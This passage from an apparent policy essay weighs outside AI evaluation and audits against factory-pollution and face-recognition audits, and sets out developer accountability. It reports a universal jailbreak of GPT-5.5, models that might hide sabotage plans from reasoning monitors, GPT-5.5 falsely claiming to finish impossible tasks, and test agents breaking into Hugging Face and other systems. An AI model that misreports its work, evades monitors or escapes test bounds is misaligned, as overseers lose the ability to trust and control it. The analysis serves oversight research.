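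An international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. Boeing also paid the salaries and managed the careers of the staff acting for the FAA, and delays to the aircraft were expensive. A 2020 report by the House transportation committee cites an internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents had perceived potential undue pressure.

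Deception contributed as well as delegation. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training airline pilots would need. Any inspector can be lied to, but FAA engineers who had followed MCAS through its development would probably have been harder to mislead, and they might have noticed that the original safety analysis no longer covered the software.

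The FAA had to decide which work to keep and which to delegate, and it couldn't do that well without understanding what had changed. In December 2020 Congress let the FAA keep delegating but required it to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and made it unlawful for managers to interfere with those employees.

An AI regulator would face the same problem with products that change faster than aircraft. It could leave most of the work to private auditors, but it would need enough experts of its own to read their full reports and repeat a few of the inspections. The FAA had the authority to demand Boeing's full analysis, whereas Illinois will start with no explicit right to read the audits it requires.

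### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who must be inspected | By whom | With what access | Who sees the result | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 (since August 2026) | Providers of general-purpose models, when the AI Office opens an evaluation | The AI Office, or independent experts the Commission appoints | The model, by technical means that include source code | The Commission, with no general duty to publish | Orders to reduce risk, restrict or withdraw; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
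| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, with two exceptions | Qualified evaluators the company appoints | "Appropriate" access, information and time | The company; the AI Office receives available reports | The company must weigh it in judging the risk; the Commission can enforce the Act |
| California SB 53 | Nobody | Nobody | None | The public and the state see the company's own reports | Fines up to $1 million, for breaking the Act |
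| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Nobody | Nobody | None | As in California | Fines up to $1 million, then $3 million, for breaking the Act |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Large frontier developers, every year | An independent auditor the developer hires | All necessary materials | The developer sees everything; the state and the public see a redacted version | Fines up to $1 million, then $3 million, if the developer broke the Act |
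| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | Nobody, under these two laws | Registered auditors; designated IVOs | Whatever the parties agree; covered audit reports must disclose gaps | The audited company | Nothing automatic; the fact of an audit can count as evidence in a lawsuit |
| White House accord | Six companies, by promise | An external auditor or evaluator | No legal right of access | No legal duty to publish | No penalty under the accord |

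## Does outside inspection make AI systems safer?

An inspection can meet every legal requirement without protecting anyone. It prevents harm only if a hazard exists, the inspector finds it, someone with the power to fix it hears of it and acts, and the fix works.

An inspector's good work can be wasted if the developer ignores the reports or its fixes fail. Suppose an inspector finds and reports half of a model's serious flaws, the developer acts on 80% of the reports, and 75% of the fixes work. With these invented figures, the inspection removes 30% of the flaws (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75). Making every fix work would raise this to 40%, as would finding two thirds of the flaws instead of half. If the developer would have found and fixed two thirds of the removed flaws without help, the inspection led to the removal of only an extra 10% of the model's serious flaws.

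Inspection can also prevent harm more directly, because a company that expects an inspector may take more care. But the company may instead take less care because it relies on the inspector to catch problems. Testing can also cause damage if an AI agent escapes the test environment.

Research on AI auditing has mostly tested whether auditors can find a hazard. In auditing games, there is always a flaw to find, and nobody has to persuade a company to fix it. Reports about frontier models cover what happens after a hazard is found, but each concerns one model or a few companies, and the developers wrote some of them. The best evidence on whether inspection changes what companies do comes from factories, where researchers could compare hundreds of sites.

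### The GPT-5.5 jailbreak

UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026. The model was good at hacking, so its safeguards mattered. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model completed the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The attack would have taken an expert an estimated 20 hours.

OpenAI used safeguards to keep this skill from ordinary users. It trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests. A fast classifier picked out conversations about cybersecurity and passed them to a second model, which blocked the riskiest replies. OpenAI could also restrict or ban suspicious accounts, and it gave verified security professionals wider access.

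The institute's testers found a universal jailbreak, a single attack that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them. It took six hours of expert work to develop and also worked over several turns when the model was acting as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the testers could not verify the final setup before OpenAI released the model, because the version they received had a configuration problem.

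The Decoder says the configuration problem was in the deployed version. That would be more worrying, because the public might have had the faulty version too. OpenAI's account is more direct evidence about its own systems, but OpenAI has an interest in the milder explanation.

OpenAI had other evidence that the safeguards worked. Outside expert red-teamers attacked them in separate campaigns, and OpenAI reports that the final configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from those campaigns. That result covers only those attacks, and OpenAI doesn't state in the card whether the final configuration blocked the institute's jailbreak.

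In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim argues that the public had only OpenAI's word that GPT-5.5 was safe to release. He thinks outside tests do limited good if the company has no duty to listen to the testers and they can't verify its fixes. He accepts that the updated safeguards may be robust, and that monitoring and account bans add some protection.

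The test probably made GPT-5.5 safer, since OpenAI changed the safeguards after learning of an attack that defeated them. But nobody outside the company can say how much safer. Even a short retest could have been useful. If the testers had broken the new version in another six hours, OpenAI would have known before the release that the fix had failed. Several days without a successful attack would have been moderately good evidence that the model was harder to break.

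### When a question changes the answer

METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report led to a different kind of change. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions the models take on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. It argued this partly because Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so people or programs reading that reasoning would probably notice plans for sabotage.

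This argument depends on how Anthropic trained the model. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out of its written reasoning while still having them. METR therefore asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including several about how it had trained the model's reasoning.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first indicated that the training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, some of them new.

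Anthropic changed its report after the review, but it had already released both models. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, so there may have been little danger to remove. The episode is good evidence that an outsider can correct a developer's beliefs about its own model, but much weaker evidence that the correction prevented any harm.

The benefit of outside inspection may come with later models. METR had recommended that Anthropic avoid unnecessary training pressure on reasoning, and it found Anthropic's suggested steps for future models promising. If Anthropic takes those steps, anyone monitoring those models will have better grounds to trust the reasoning they read.

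The review also depended heavily on Anthropic's honesty. METR couldn't directly verify the company's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It planned to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's checklist answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers. A company determined to lie might have got through this process, but Anthropic volunteered that its first answer was wrong, which such a company would be unlikely to do.

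METR's exercise inside Anthropic in March 2026 also gave the company problems to work on.

In other cases a developer hears about a problem and releases the model anyway. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, and the model falsely claimed to have completed it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI published this result in the model's system card. Releasing the model may have been reasonable, because Apollo found no evidence that it posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophe through scheming than earlier models. But someone who relies on the model to write software might have preferred OpenAI to fix the false claims first.

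### What would have happened without the inspector?

Developers sometimes find a hazard and act on it without outside help. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In the company's own safety tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. The Hugging Face break-in and the investigations that followed may have made OpenAI more cautious. Still, if an outside evaluator had reported the same flaw a week later, people might have credited the evaluator for a decision OpenAI would have made anyway.

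METR's question about training pressure is the clearest case here of an outsider making a difference. Anthropic had already given its answer and changed it only when METR asked for more. Anthropic's internal review team might have raised the same point eventually, but METR raised it before the company published its report.

CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent is also fairly convincing evidence for outside inspection, because it took an unusual combination of skills in conventional hacking and in hijacking AI agents. It's harder to say what UK AISI added to the testing of GPT-5.5, since OpenAI's other red-teamers were also finding jailbreaks and might have found the universal jailbreak that UK AISI found. But those red-teamers were outsiders as well, so their work doesn't show what OpenAI would have found alone.

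Nobody can work out a success rate from public cases like these, because the public may never hear about warnings that companies ignored or flaws they quietly fixed.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Researchers need to compare similar companies under different systems of inspection to measure its effect properly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, India, to make such a comparison in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The state had required highly polluting factories to hire outside auditors since 1996. The auditors visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent their reports to the regulator.

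The factories chose and paid the auditors, and the system worked badly. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Most were textile factories, which cost around 40,000 rupees to audit properly, so many auditors had presumably skipped some of the measurements. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements showed that 59% did.

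The experiment covered 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. Duflo and colleagues randomly put about half of them under new rules. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

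| Measure | Factories that hired their own auditor | Factories under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings that fell just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Independent particle readings that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Average pollution after the experiment | Baseline | 0.21 standard deviations lower |
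| Readings truly within the limit after the experiment | 57% | 60% (no clear difference) |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at factories under the new rules, so most of the improvement seems to have come from changing the auditors' incentives rather than from finding more honest auditors.

Pollution fell, but this result is less certain. The drop was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings varied), which is modest. It came mainly from water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. A few factories in the comparison group had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimated drop to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping the readings because those factories had a record of violations and their other readings were high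 too.

Pollution fell even though the share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the dirtiest factories cut their pollution most and many of them stayed over the limit. These factories also had the most to fear from an honest report. When inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the regulator's responses were threats of closure or orders to cut off a factory's utilities, compared with under 10% when pollution was less than 50% over the limit.

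Both groups of factories had outside auditors, so the experiment compared a good system of inspection with a bad one and didn't measure how much either improves on no inspection. It also tested the new rules together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but Duflo and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements.

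A tentative estimate, based mostly on rough assumptions about the damage pollution does, puts the reform's cost at about $1,300 per factory and its benefits at $7,300. The results might also have faded after two years, for example if the engineers had started colluding with the auditors.

### Naming companies in public

An early AI audit got results through publicity, although the companies hadn't invited it and no law required it. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Their study, *Gender Shades*, named IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese service Face++, and reported that all three programs made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women.

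All three companies released new versions within seven months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reported a second round of tests, in which the companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The second round also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's program was wrong for 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and that of Kairos, a smaller company, was wrong for 22.5%.

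The public criticism probably had an effect, since Amazon and Kairos, which escaped it, did much worse. But Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier results for those two companies, so they may have been improving too. The named companies weren't chosen at random. They also knew what kind of test to expect, so part of their improvement might not extend to other photographs.

Fewer errors don't always make a system safer. A program that classifies darker-skinned women more accurately treats them more equally, but it could also make surveillance of them more effective. The audit measured equal treatment but couldn't measure the effect on surveillance.

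### New York's missing audits

New York City tried to make audits of AI routine. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers who use certain software to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software.

Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required audit reports and notices to applicants. The students found 18 reports and 13 notices. The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with neither document on its website may therefore be exempt, may have misread the law, or may be ignoring it.

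The city did little to check whether companies were complying with the law. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had received only two complaints in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

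Relying on complaints was a poor way to enforce this law, because applicants can't easily complain about software they don't know an employer is using. Even the published audits may not have changed much, because the law requires employers to publish how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, but doesn't require them to stop using a tool that scores badly.

### What carries over to frontier AI?

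The Gujarat experiment gives good reason to change who chooses and pays AI evaluators, even if today's evaluators are honest. Nothing suggests that METR or Apollo invents results, as some of the Gujarat auditors apparently did, so their reporting has less room to become more honest. But evaluators who need to be invited back may still be lenient. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors may behave better in markets where a few firms have reputations to protect, but add that recent American experience suggests reputation isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

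Assigning evaluators at random would be harder for frontier AI, which has few evaluators, each specialising in different risks, whereas Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could all take the same measurements. An outside body could still assign an evaluator from a short list for each risk. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments would suit a team that has to learn how a frontier developer trains its models.

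Having a second team repeat a sample of each evaluator's tests would be easier to arrange, and that team should also check fixes. In Gujarat both teams measured the same pollutants in the same way, so a large and regular difference suggested that the auditor was cheating. Two honest teams testing an AI model could easily disagree, because one might be better at elicitation or might design a different harness. Tying evaluators' pay to agreement with a second team would therefore be unfair, and might discourage them from reporting a flaw that only they had found.

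AI evaluators also lack a numerical threshold for when a model is safe enough to release, whereas a regulator can hold a factory to a legal limit of 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre. METR's three readings of the same GPT-5.6 Sol runs show how much reasonable measurements can differ.

Publicly naming companies is more likely to work for faults that customers notice and developers can correct without making the product less useful. GPT-5.5's false claims to have finished a task are one example, and a yearly public comparison of such claims across companies might well reduce them. But publishing a working jailbreak could help criminals before the developer fixes it. Refusing more requests can also make a model less useful to security professionals, so its developer has mixed incentives that the makers of face-analysis software didn't have.

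New York's enforcement problem should be easier to avoid with frontier AI. A city can't readily tell which of its many employers use hiring software, but there are few frontier developers and regulators know who they are. Illinois officials could check in an afternoon whether every large developer had hired an auditor, but they would find it much harder to judge the quality of the audit, especially from a redacted copy.

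The fall in pollution may be the hardest result to reproduce, because it probably depended on penalties for pollution itself. The EU can have a model withdrawn, so an honest evaluation could lead to a similar penalty for a careless developer. But the fines in Illinois are for breaking the Act, not for having a dangerous model.

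## Does adding inspectors weaken the developer's responsibility?

A developer that expects outsiders to check its model may check less carefully itself. After an accident, it may also point to the outsiders as proof that it took care. People easily confuse these two problems because they use the word "responsibility" for at least four things.

### Four meanings of responsibility

Suppose a company asks an evaluator to test whether its new chatbot would help people commit fraud. The evaluator finds nothing alarming, the company releases the chatbot, and criminals use it to defraud thousands of pensioners.

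The company and the evaluator shared the task of checking. Someone should also be answerable, meaning they must explain their conduct to a person or body entitled to judge it, such as a court or a legislature. Someone may deserve moral blame for acting badly. Someone may also be liable, meaning the law makes them pay for the harm or punishes them for it.

Someone can have one of these four without the others. In many countries a manufacturer has to pay for injuries from a defective product however careful it was, so it can be liable without being to blame. An executive who ignored a warning may be to blame without having broken any law.

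Sharing the checking doesn't by itself reduce the other three. A restaurant owner who serves rotten chicken can't excuse it by saying that a health inspector passed the kitchen last month. If the inspector took a bribe, the inspector is also to blame, but the owner is no less to blame. Adding an outside evaluator can even strengthen answerability, because a court can compare the company's account with the evaluator's.

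Liability is the easiest of the three to dilute, because damages are a fixed sum that can be divided. A court that awards the pensioners $10 million might order the company to pay $7 million and the evaluator $3 million. Some legal systems let victims collect the full sum from either party, which helps them if the other is bankrupt, but a company that pays in full may still recover part of it from the evaluator. Adding an evaluator could therefore reduce what the developer pays for carelessness, unless the law or the contract between them prevents it.

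### Too many hands

Even if nobody's share of the blame shrinks, outsiders may not be able to tell who is to blame. In the fraud case, an engineer trained the model, a manager set the deadline, the evaluator wrote a report and an executive approved the release. Each did a small part and knew only some of the facts.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), which is about governments, he rejected the two usual ways of dealing with it, which are to hold the person at the top responsible for everything or to hold the whole organisation responsible. He thought that both distort the idea of responsibility, and that it is better to ask what each person caused and whether they acted willingly and knowingly.

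*Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) explains how to hold individuals responsible after a disaster. One method is to describe the failure more narrowly. In 2010 an explosion on a BP drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and released nearly 5 million barrels of oil. It may be impossible to hold any individual responsible for the whole spill, but investigators have a better chance of finding out who skipped the usual safety precautions. Similarly, nobody could say which person made GPT-5.5 vulnerable to the UK institute's jailbreak. But somebody at OpenAI decided to release the model before the institute had verified the final safeguards, and OpenAI could presumably name that person.

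Thompson also argues that executives can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake even if they didn't foresee that exact mistake, because some kinds of mistake are so common that any competent official should guard against them. This makes "our evaluator found nothing" a weak excuse for a frontier developer, which knows that tests miss things.

He concedes that investigators using this method may identify everyone who made a mistake and still find that the harm is far greater than their combined faults. He therefore wants organisations to appoint specific people in advance to monitor how the organisation works and to fix or report its defects. If those people neglect the job, he writes, "we will know whom to blame".

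Thompson admits that this solution involves more people, which weakens the problem of many hands as a general argument against inspectors. He thinks each new overseer should have a precise duty and no conflicting one. The American agency that supervised offshore drilling did not meet the second condition, because it was also supposed to promote drilling.

His best example concerns credit rating agencies, which gave high ratings to nearly worthless securities before the financial crisis of 2007. The banks that sold the securities chose and paid the agencies, and this work brought Moody's, one of the largest agencies, almost half its revenue in the year before the collapse. The US Senate later approved a plan for an independent board that would assign an agency to each new security of this kind, but Congress dropped the plan from the final law. The board would have added a participant to an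 already crowded system, but it would have had one clear job, and the public would have known whom to question if it kept assigning bad agencies.

### Comfort in place of control

A precise duty can still be the wrong one. The accounting scholar Michael Power made this argument about auditing in general in *The Audit Society* (1997). The public wants reassurance about something hard to observe, such as the quality of a hospital's care. Auditors can't watch every operation, so they check the hospital's system for monitoring its own quality. The hospital then puts effort into producing the records auditors want to see. The audit may reassure everybody although no outsider has looked at the care itself. If a scandal follows, people tend to demand more audits rather than ask whether auditing works.

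Power's argument applies well to the audits that Illinois will require, because a developer with a vague safety framework and perfect records could pass them. It applies less well to an evaluator who attacks the model directly, because a working jailbreak is evidence about the model itself.

Power's later paper, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2021), studies how keeping an audit trail shapes the people who keep it, and argues that auditing is "not inherently value-subverting" and may even add value. Suppose a developer records which executive approved each release and which test results they had read. An auditor who only confirms that the record exists provides reassurance, but one who reads it and asks why the executive approved a release despite a bad result makes that executive answerable.

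Audit-washing means using an audit to make a system look safer than the evidence justifies. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, warn that current approaches to auditing AI "can be actively harmful". They think internal audits easily turn into safety-washing, and that industry-led audits and standards lack credibility and undermine other efforts. An empty audit can undermine those efforts by satisfying the public's demand for a real one. *Fairness Audits as Theater*, published in ICLR Blogposts, makes a similar complaint about audits for discrimination, calling them "legitimation theater" that creates a false sense that someone has dealt with the problem.

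Both of these critiques are mainly objections to weak audits that people mistake for strong ones, not arguments for leaving developers alone. Manheim and colleagues consider external audits better than internal ones if there are credible standards, and the fairness critique is an argument for oversight that includes affected people.

### An evaluator that declined the title

Some observers mistook METR for the auditor of GPT-4 and Claude because its predecessor had tested both models in early 2023. METR responded that nobody should think it had audited either model. It described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations that did not provide "meaningful oversight".

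METR gave several reasons. It had worked under a confidentiality agreement and had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody formally expected its findings to influence the decision to release the models. It also lacked the access a proper evaluation would need, because OpenAI had not let the testers fine-tune GPT-4 or try the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems.

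OpenAI had acknowledged these limits in its own report on GPT-4 and written that a reliable judgement would require tests of the final version, so the developer and the evaluator agreed about what had happened. But people who knew only that an outside group had tested the model could easily assume that the group had approved it.

The correction mattered because it made clear that anyone who wanted to know why OpenAI considered GPT-4 safe enough to release had to ask OpenAI. METR's predecessor had done a small part of the checking, but it had no say in the release and couldn't publish a warning.

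METR never had a duty to warn the public, so its disclaimer did not disown one. If an evaluator had accepted that duty and then gone back on it, it would be fair to say that its disclaimer started the problem of many hands. The developer advertises its outside testers, the testers say that they only ran a few experiments, and nobody vouches for the model. METR's disclaimer would still have been more useful if OpenAI had printed it next to its first mention of the outside tests.

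### Who has to prove what?

Some of the harshest critics of evaluators are campaigners who want governments to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). They argue that evaluations help AI companies by shifting the burden of proof onto everyone else.

The campaigners' argument begins with a 2023 warning from many leading AI scientists that AI could cause human extinction. Those scientists disagree widely about how likely this is and how to prevent it. The campaigners think that if experts can't agree on whether a project might kill everybody, the people running it should have to prove that it won't. When evaluators test a model, however, the company may carry on unless somebody shows that the model is dangerous. Outside evaluators often do this work with public or charitable money and whatever access the company allows. The UK institute says that its tests are not comprehensive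 and that it doesn't aim to declare any system safe.

The campaigners also point out that finding a danger achieves little if nobody has to act on it. Apollo's account of how its work reduces risk assumed that regulations would require both external audits and a response to worrying results. The campaigners would rather spend the money and talent on getting such rules passed. They add that evaluators who depend on companies for access are afraid to criticise those companies. A related worry is that even accurate findings can do damage, because a minister who hears that this year's model can't cause a catastrophe may stop worrying about next year's.

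The point about the burden of proof is strong because nobody can currently prove that a frontier model is safe, and it is also very hard to prove in advance that one would cause a catastrophe. If neither side can prove its case, the side with the burden loses. Requiring developers to prove safety would therefore stop many releases, while requiring outsiders to prove danger would stop very few.

But evaluators didn't create the present rule. In most countries a new kind of product is legal until lawmakers restrict it, and AI companies were releasing models without outside tests before METR existed. The campaigners have a stronger case if they claim only that evaluators make this rule look more respectable than it is.

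Defenders of evaluators also reply that some of the missing regulation now exists, notably in the EU, and that lawmakers find it hard to require a test that nobody knows how to run. From 1938, American law required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and from 1962 they also had to show that it worked. Public anger over poisonings helped to pass both laws, but officials also needed people who could judge the evidence.

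The two sides mainly disagree about what to do first. The campaigners accept that evaluations would make sense under a law that banned dangerous capabilities, and such a law would need evaluators to determine which models have them. The campaigners are right to see voluntary tests as an obstacle if lawmakers treat them as a substitute for regulation, but the defenders are right if lawmakers treat them as a trial run. Illinois could support either view, since it might have passed a stronger law if auditors had seemed less reassuring, or no audit law at all if auditing had seemed impossible.

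### Outside reports and the excuse of ignorance

Evaluators' reports can take away a company's excuses, which is the best reply to the charge that evaluators protect companies. Farley and Lansang (2025) draw on financial auditing to argue that audits could make developers accountable for the effects of AI if governments required the audits, set standards and supervised professional auditors. *Outsider Oversight*, by Raji, Xu and colleagues, looks at fields other than AI and concludes that holding developers accountable depends on letting third parties take part effectively.

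In Thompson's terms, someone accused of causing harm can say that they didn't cause it or that they didn't know. An outside report makes it much harder for a developer to say it didn't know. For example, OpenAI published Apollo's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task. If a false claim like this ruins a customer's project, OpenAI can't say it didn't know about the problem. Without the published finding, the customer might need a lawsuit to find out what the company knew.

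A clean report can have the opposite effect. The company in the fraud example could say that it asked specialists and they found nothing. The strength of this excuse depends on what the specialists checked. If the company gave them three days and a version of the chatbot that couldn't send emails, the clean result is weak evidence about the product. Outsiders can only judge this if the evaluator publishes the limits of the test, as METR eventually did for GPT-4.

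A developer can also keep claiming ignorance if it never asks for an outside report, which is a good reason to make inspection compulsory.

### When does a second checker stop helping?

The other danger is that the developer tests less thoroughly because it relies on the evaluator. An example with invented numbers shows how much less thorough the developer's testing would have to be to cancel out the evaluator's help.

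Suppose the developer working alone misses 5% of hazards and the evaluator misses 40%. If their mistakes are independent, the evaluator also misses 40% of the hazards that the developer missed. Out of 1,000 hazards, the developer misses 50 and the evaluator catches 30 of those, so 20 hazards, or 2%, get past both.

Suppose the developer becomes less careful. The evaluator still misses 40% of whatever the developer lets through, so the joint miss rate returns to 5% when the developer misses 12.5% (0.05 ÷ 0.4). The developer would have to miss more than two and a half times as much as before for the public to be worse off than with no evaluator.

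That margin shrinks if the evaluator tends to miss the same hazards as the developer.

| | Independent mistakes | Overlapping mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the developer's misses that the evaluator also misses | 40% | 80% |
| Hazards that get past both, if the developer doesn't relax | 2% | 4% |
| Developer's miss rate at which the benefit disappears | 12.5% | 6.25% |

When the evaluator tends to miss the same problems as the developer, a developer that lets its miss rate rise by a quarter cancels out the benefit of the evaluator's work. This can happen even if the evaluator is as skilled overall as one whose mistakes don't overlap with the developer's.

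The 6.25% figure is slightly pessimistic because it assumes that the evaluator also misses 80% of the additional hazards. A developer that relaxes will probably start missing easier ones. If the evaluator still misses 400 of the 1,000 hazards overall, including 40 of the developer's original 50, it misses 360 of the other 950, or about 38%. If the additional hazards are typical of those 950, the benefit disappears when the developer misses about 7.6% of all hazards.

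Evaluators and developers are likely to miss some of the same problems in AI testing. They hire from the same small group of people, often use similar tests, and may both rely on reading the model's reasoning. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them could get past both. An evaluator who looks for different problems in a different way may therefore add more safety than one who is better at the developer's own tests.

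The political scientist Scott Sagan studied a similar problem in guarding nuclear sites. In his 2004 article, *Problem of Redundancy Problem*, he warns that adding security forces can increase the risks they are supposed to reduce. Bunn (2004) agrees in his reply, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, that guards, unlike spare machine parts, affect one another's performance. He adds that the same issue arises almost wherever someone decides how many people to assign to a safety-critical task.

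Sagan identified three ways extra protection can go wrong. One is that it can create a new way for everything to fail at once. Institutional Investor's *Fail Safe Operations Failing to Be Safe* retells two of his examples. Extra engines make it less likely that an aircraft loses all its power, but more likely that one engine explodes and brings the aircraft down. Extra bodyguards make it more likely that one of them is an infiltrator. Embedded evaluators carry a similar risk. If each of six evaluators had a 1% chance of leaking something disastrous, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 6%.

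Sagan's second problem is shirking, where each guard relies on the others. This is the relaxation in the calculation. The third is overcompensation, where people who feel better protected take bigger risks. A developer might test as carefully as ever but release a more dangerous model because evaluators had looked at it. If the evaluator cuts the miss rate from 5% to 2% but the new model has 2,500 hazards instead of 1,000, 50 get through in both cases.

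The calculation shows how much relaxation would be too much, but not whether developers relax at all. The prospect of inspection might even make them more careful. If the developer in the example cut its miss rate to 4%, only 1.6% of hazards would get past both independent checkers.

The evaluator can make it harder for the developer to shirk by asking for the developer's results before sharing its own. A regulator could then see how many hazards each found independently, and notice if the developer's share began to fall.

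### Keeping responsibility in place

Making auditors liable would give them a reason to be careful, but courts have often hesitated to let everyone who relied on an audit sue. In 1931 New York's highest court ruled on a claim by a lender that had relied on an accounting firm's audit of a company that then collapsed. It held that the lender could sue the accountants for fraud but not for ordinary negligence, because it feared that one careless mistake would otherwise expose auditors to unlimited claims from people they had never dealt with. Congress was stricter about newly issued shares in 1933, letting investors sue an auditor who certified false figures for the sale. The auditor is liable unless it can show that it investigated reasonably.

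Frontier AI makes the court's worry more serious. A small nonprofit like METR could never pay for the damage from a catastrophe, and the threat of ruin might drive it out of the field or lead it to fill every report with disclaimers. Developers could also use an auditor's liability to reduce their own. A sensible rule would punish auditors who lie, hide a conflict of interest or skip work they claim to have done, but not honest auditors who miss a problem that is hard to detect. It would also leave the developer liable for the full harm, whatever the auditor did.

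An insurer also has a reason to inspect the developer, because it loses money if the developer's carelessness leads to a claim. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to examine the boilers it insured. An AI insurer could similarly charge more for a model with weak safeguards, or refuse to cover it until the developer fixes them. However, a fully insured developer may take less care because the insurer will pay for any losses. Insurers usually limit this by making customers pay part of each loss.

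Insurance works worst for the largest harms. If a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected damage is $1 billion a year. But if the developer and its insurer can pay at most $10 billion between them, they expect to pay only $100 million a year, so their financial incentive to prevent the damage is a tenth of what it should be. Insurers also have few past losses to use in estimating the odds. Insurance may therefore suit fraud or faulty software much better than catastrophes.

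Liability and insurance don't ensure that anyone explains the decision to release a model. To get an explanation, the public needs to know who made the decision. Since 2016, British banks have had to assign important duties to named senior managers, and regulators can penalise a manager who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. An AI law could require developers to make a named senior manager responsible for each release under the same rule.

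A company might choose a scapegoat, so the law should require it to name the person who really had the power to stop the release, not a head of safety whom the chief executive can overrule. Thompson also warns against the ritual in which a leader publicly "takes responsibility", suffers little for it, and ends the search for anyone else at fault. Naming the decision-maker should start an investigation that also examines everyone else who contributed.

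The named person should also have to respond to the evaluator's findings, much as the US transport secretary has to respond to the National Transportation Safety Board. The board investigates accidents but can't order anyone to change anything. When it sends the secretary a recommendation, though, the secretary has to reply in writing within 90 days and explain any refusal. OpenAI voluntarily did something similar when it recorded why it had turned down some of the reviewers' advice on gpt-oss.

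When an evaluator reports a serious flaw in a frontier model, the decision-maker should reply before the model is released. They could fix the flaw, dispute the finding or accept the risk, but would have to give their reasons in writing. A regulator should read the full reply, and the public could see a version without details that would help an attacker. Written replies won't fix anything if the regulator files them without acting on them. But a duty to reply adds little work, and it lets the evaluator report a problem without taking over the decision. If the developer releases the model anyway and the flaw causes harm, a court will have the warning, the reply and the name of the person who signed it.

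## Who answered for the AI incidents of 2026?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test attacked organisations and people outside the tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Claude models got into the systems of three organisations during tests that Anthropic ran with a contractor. Agents that UK AISI was testing targeted real people. In each case, people were responsible for designing, setting up and monitoring the test, so it should be possible to say who answered for the result.

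### The breach of Hugging Face

The Hugging Face breach began with ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. OpenAI ran it on tens of thousands of agents at once, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. Between 11 and 13 July the agents got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents ran code on 41 of the machines or processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

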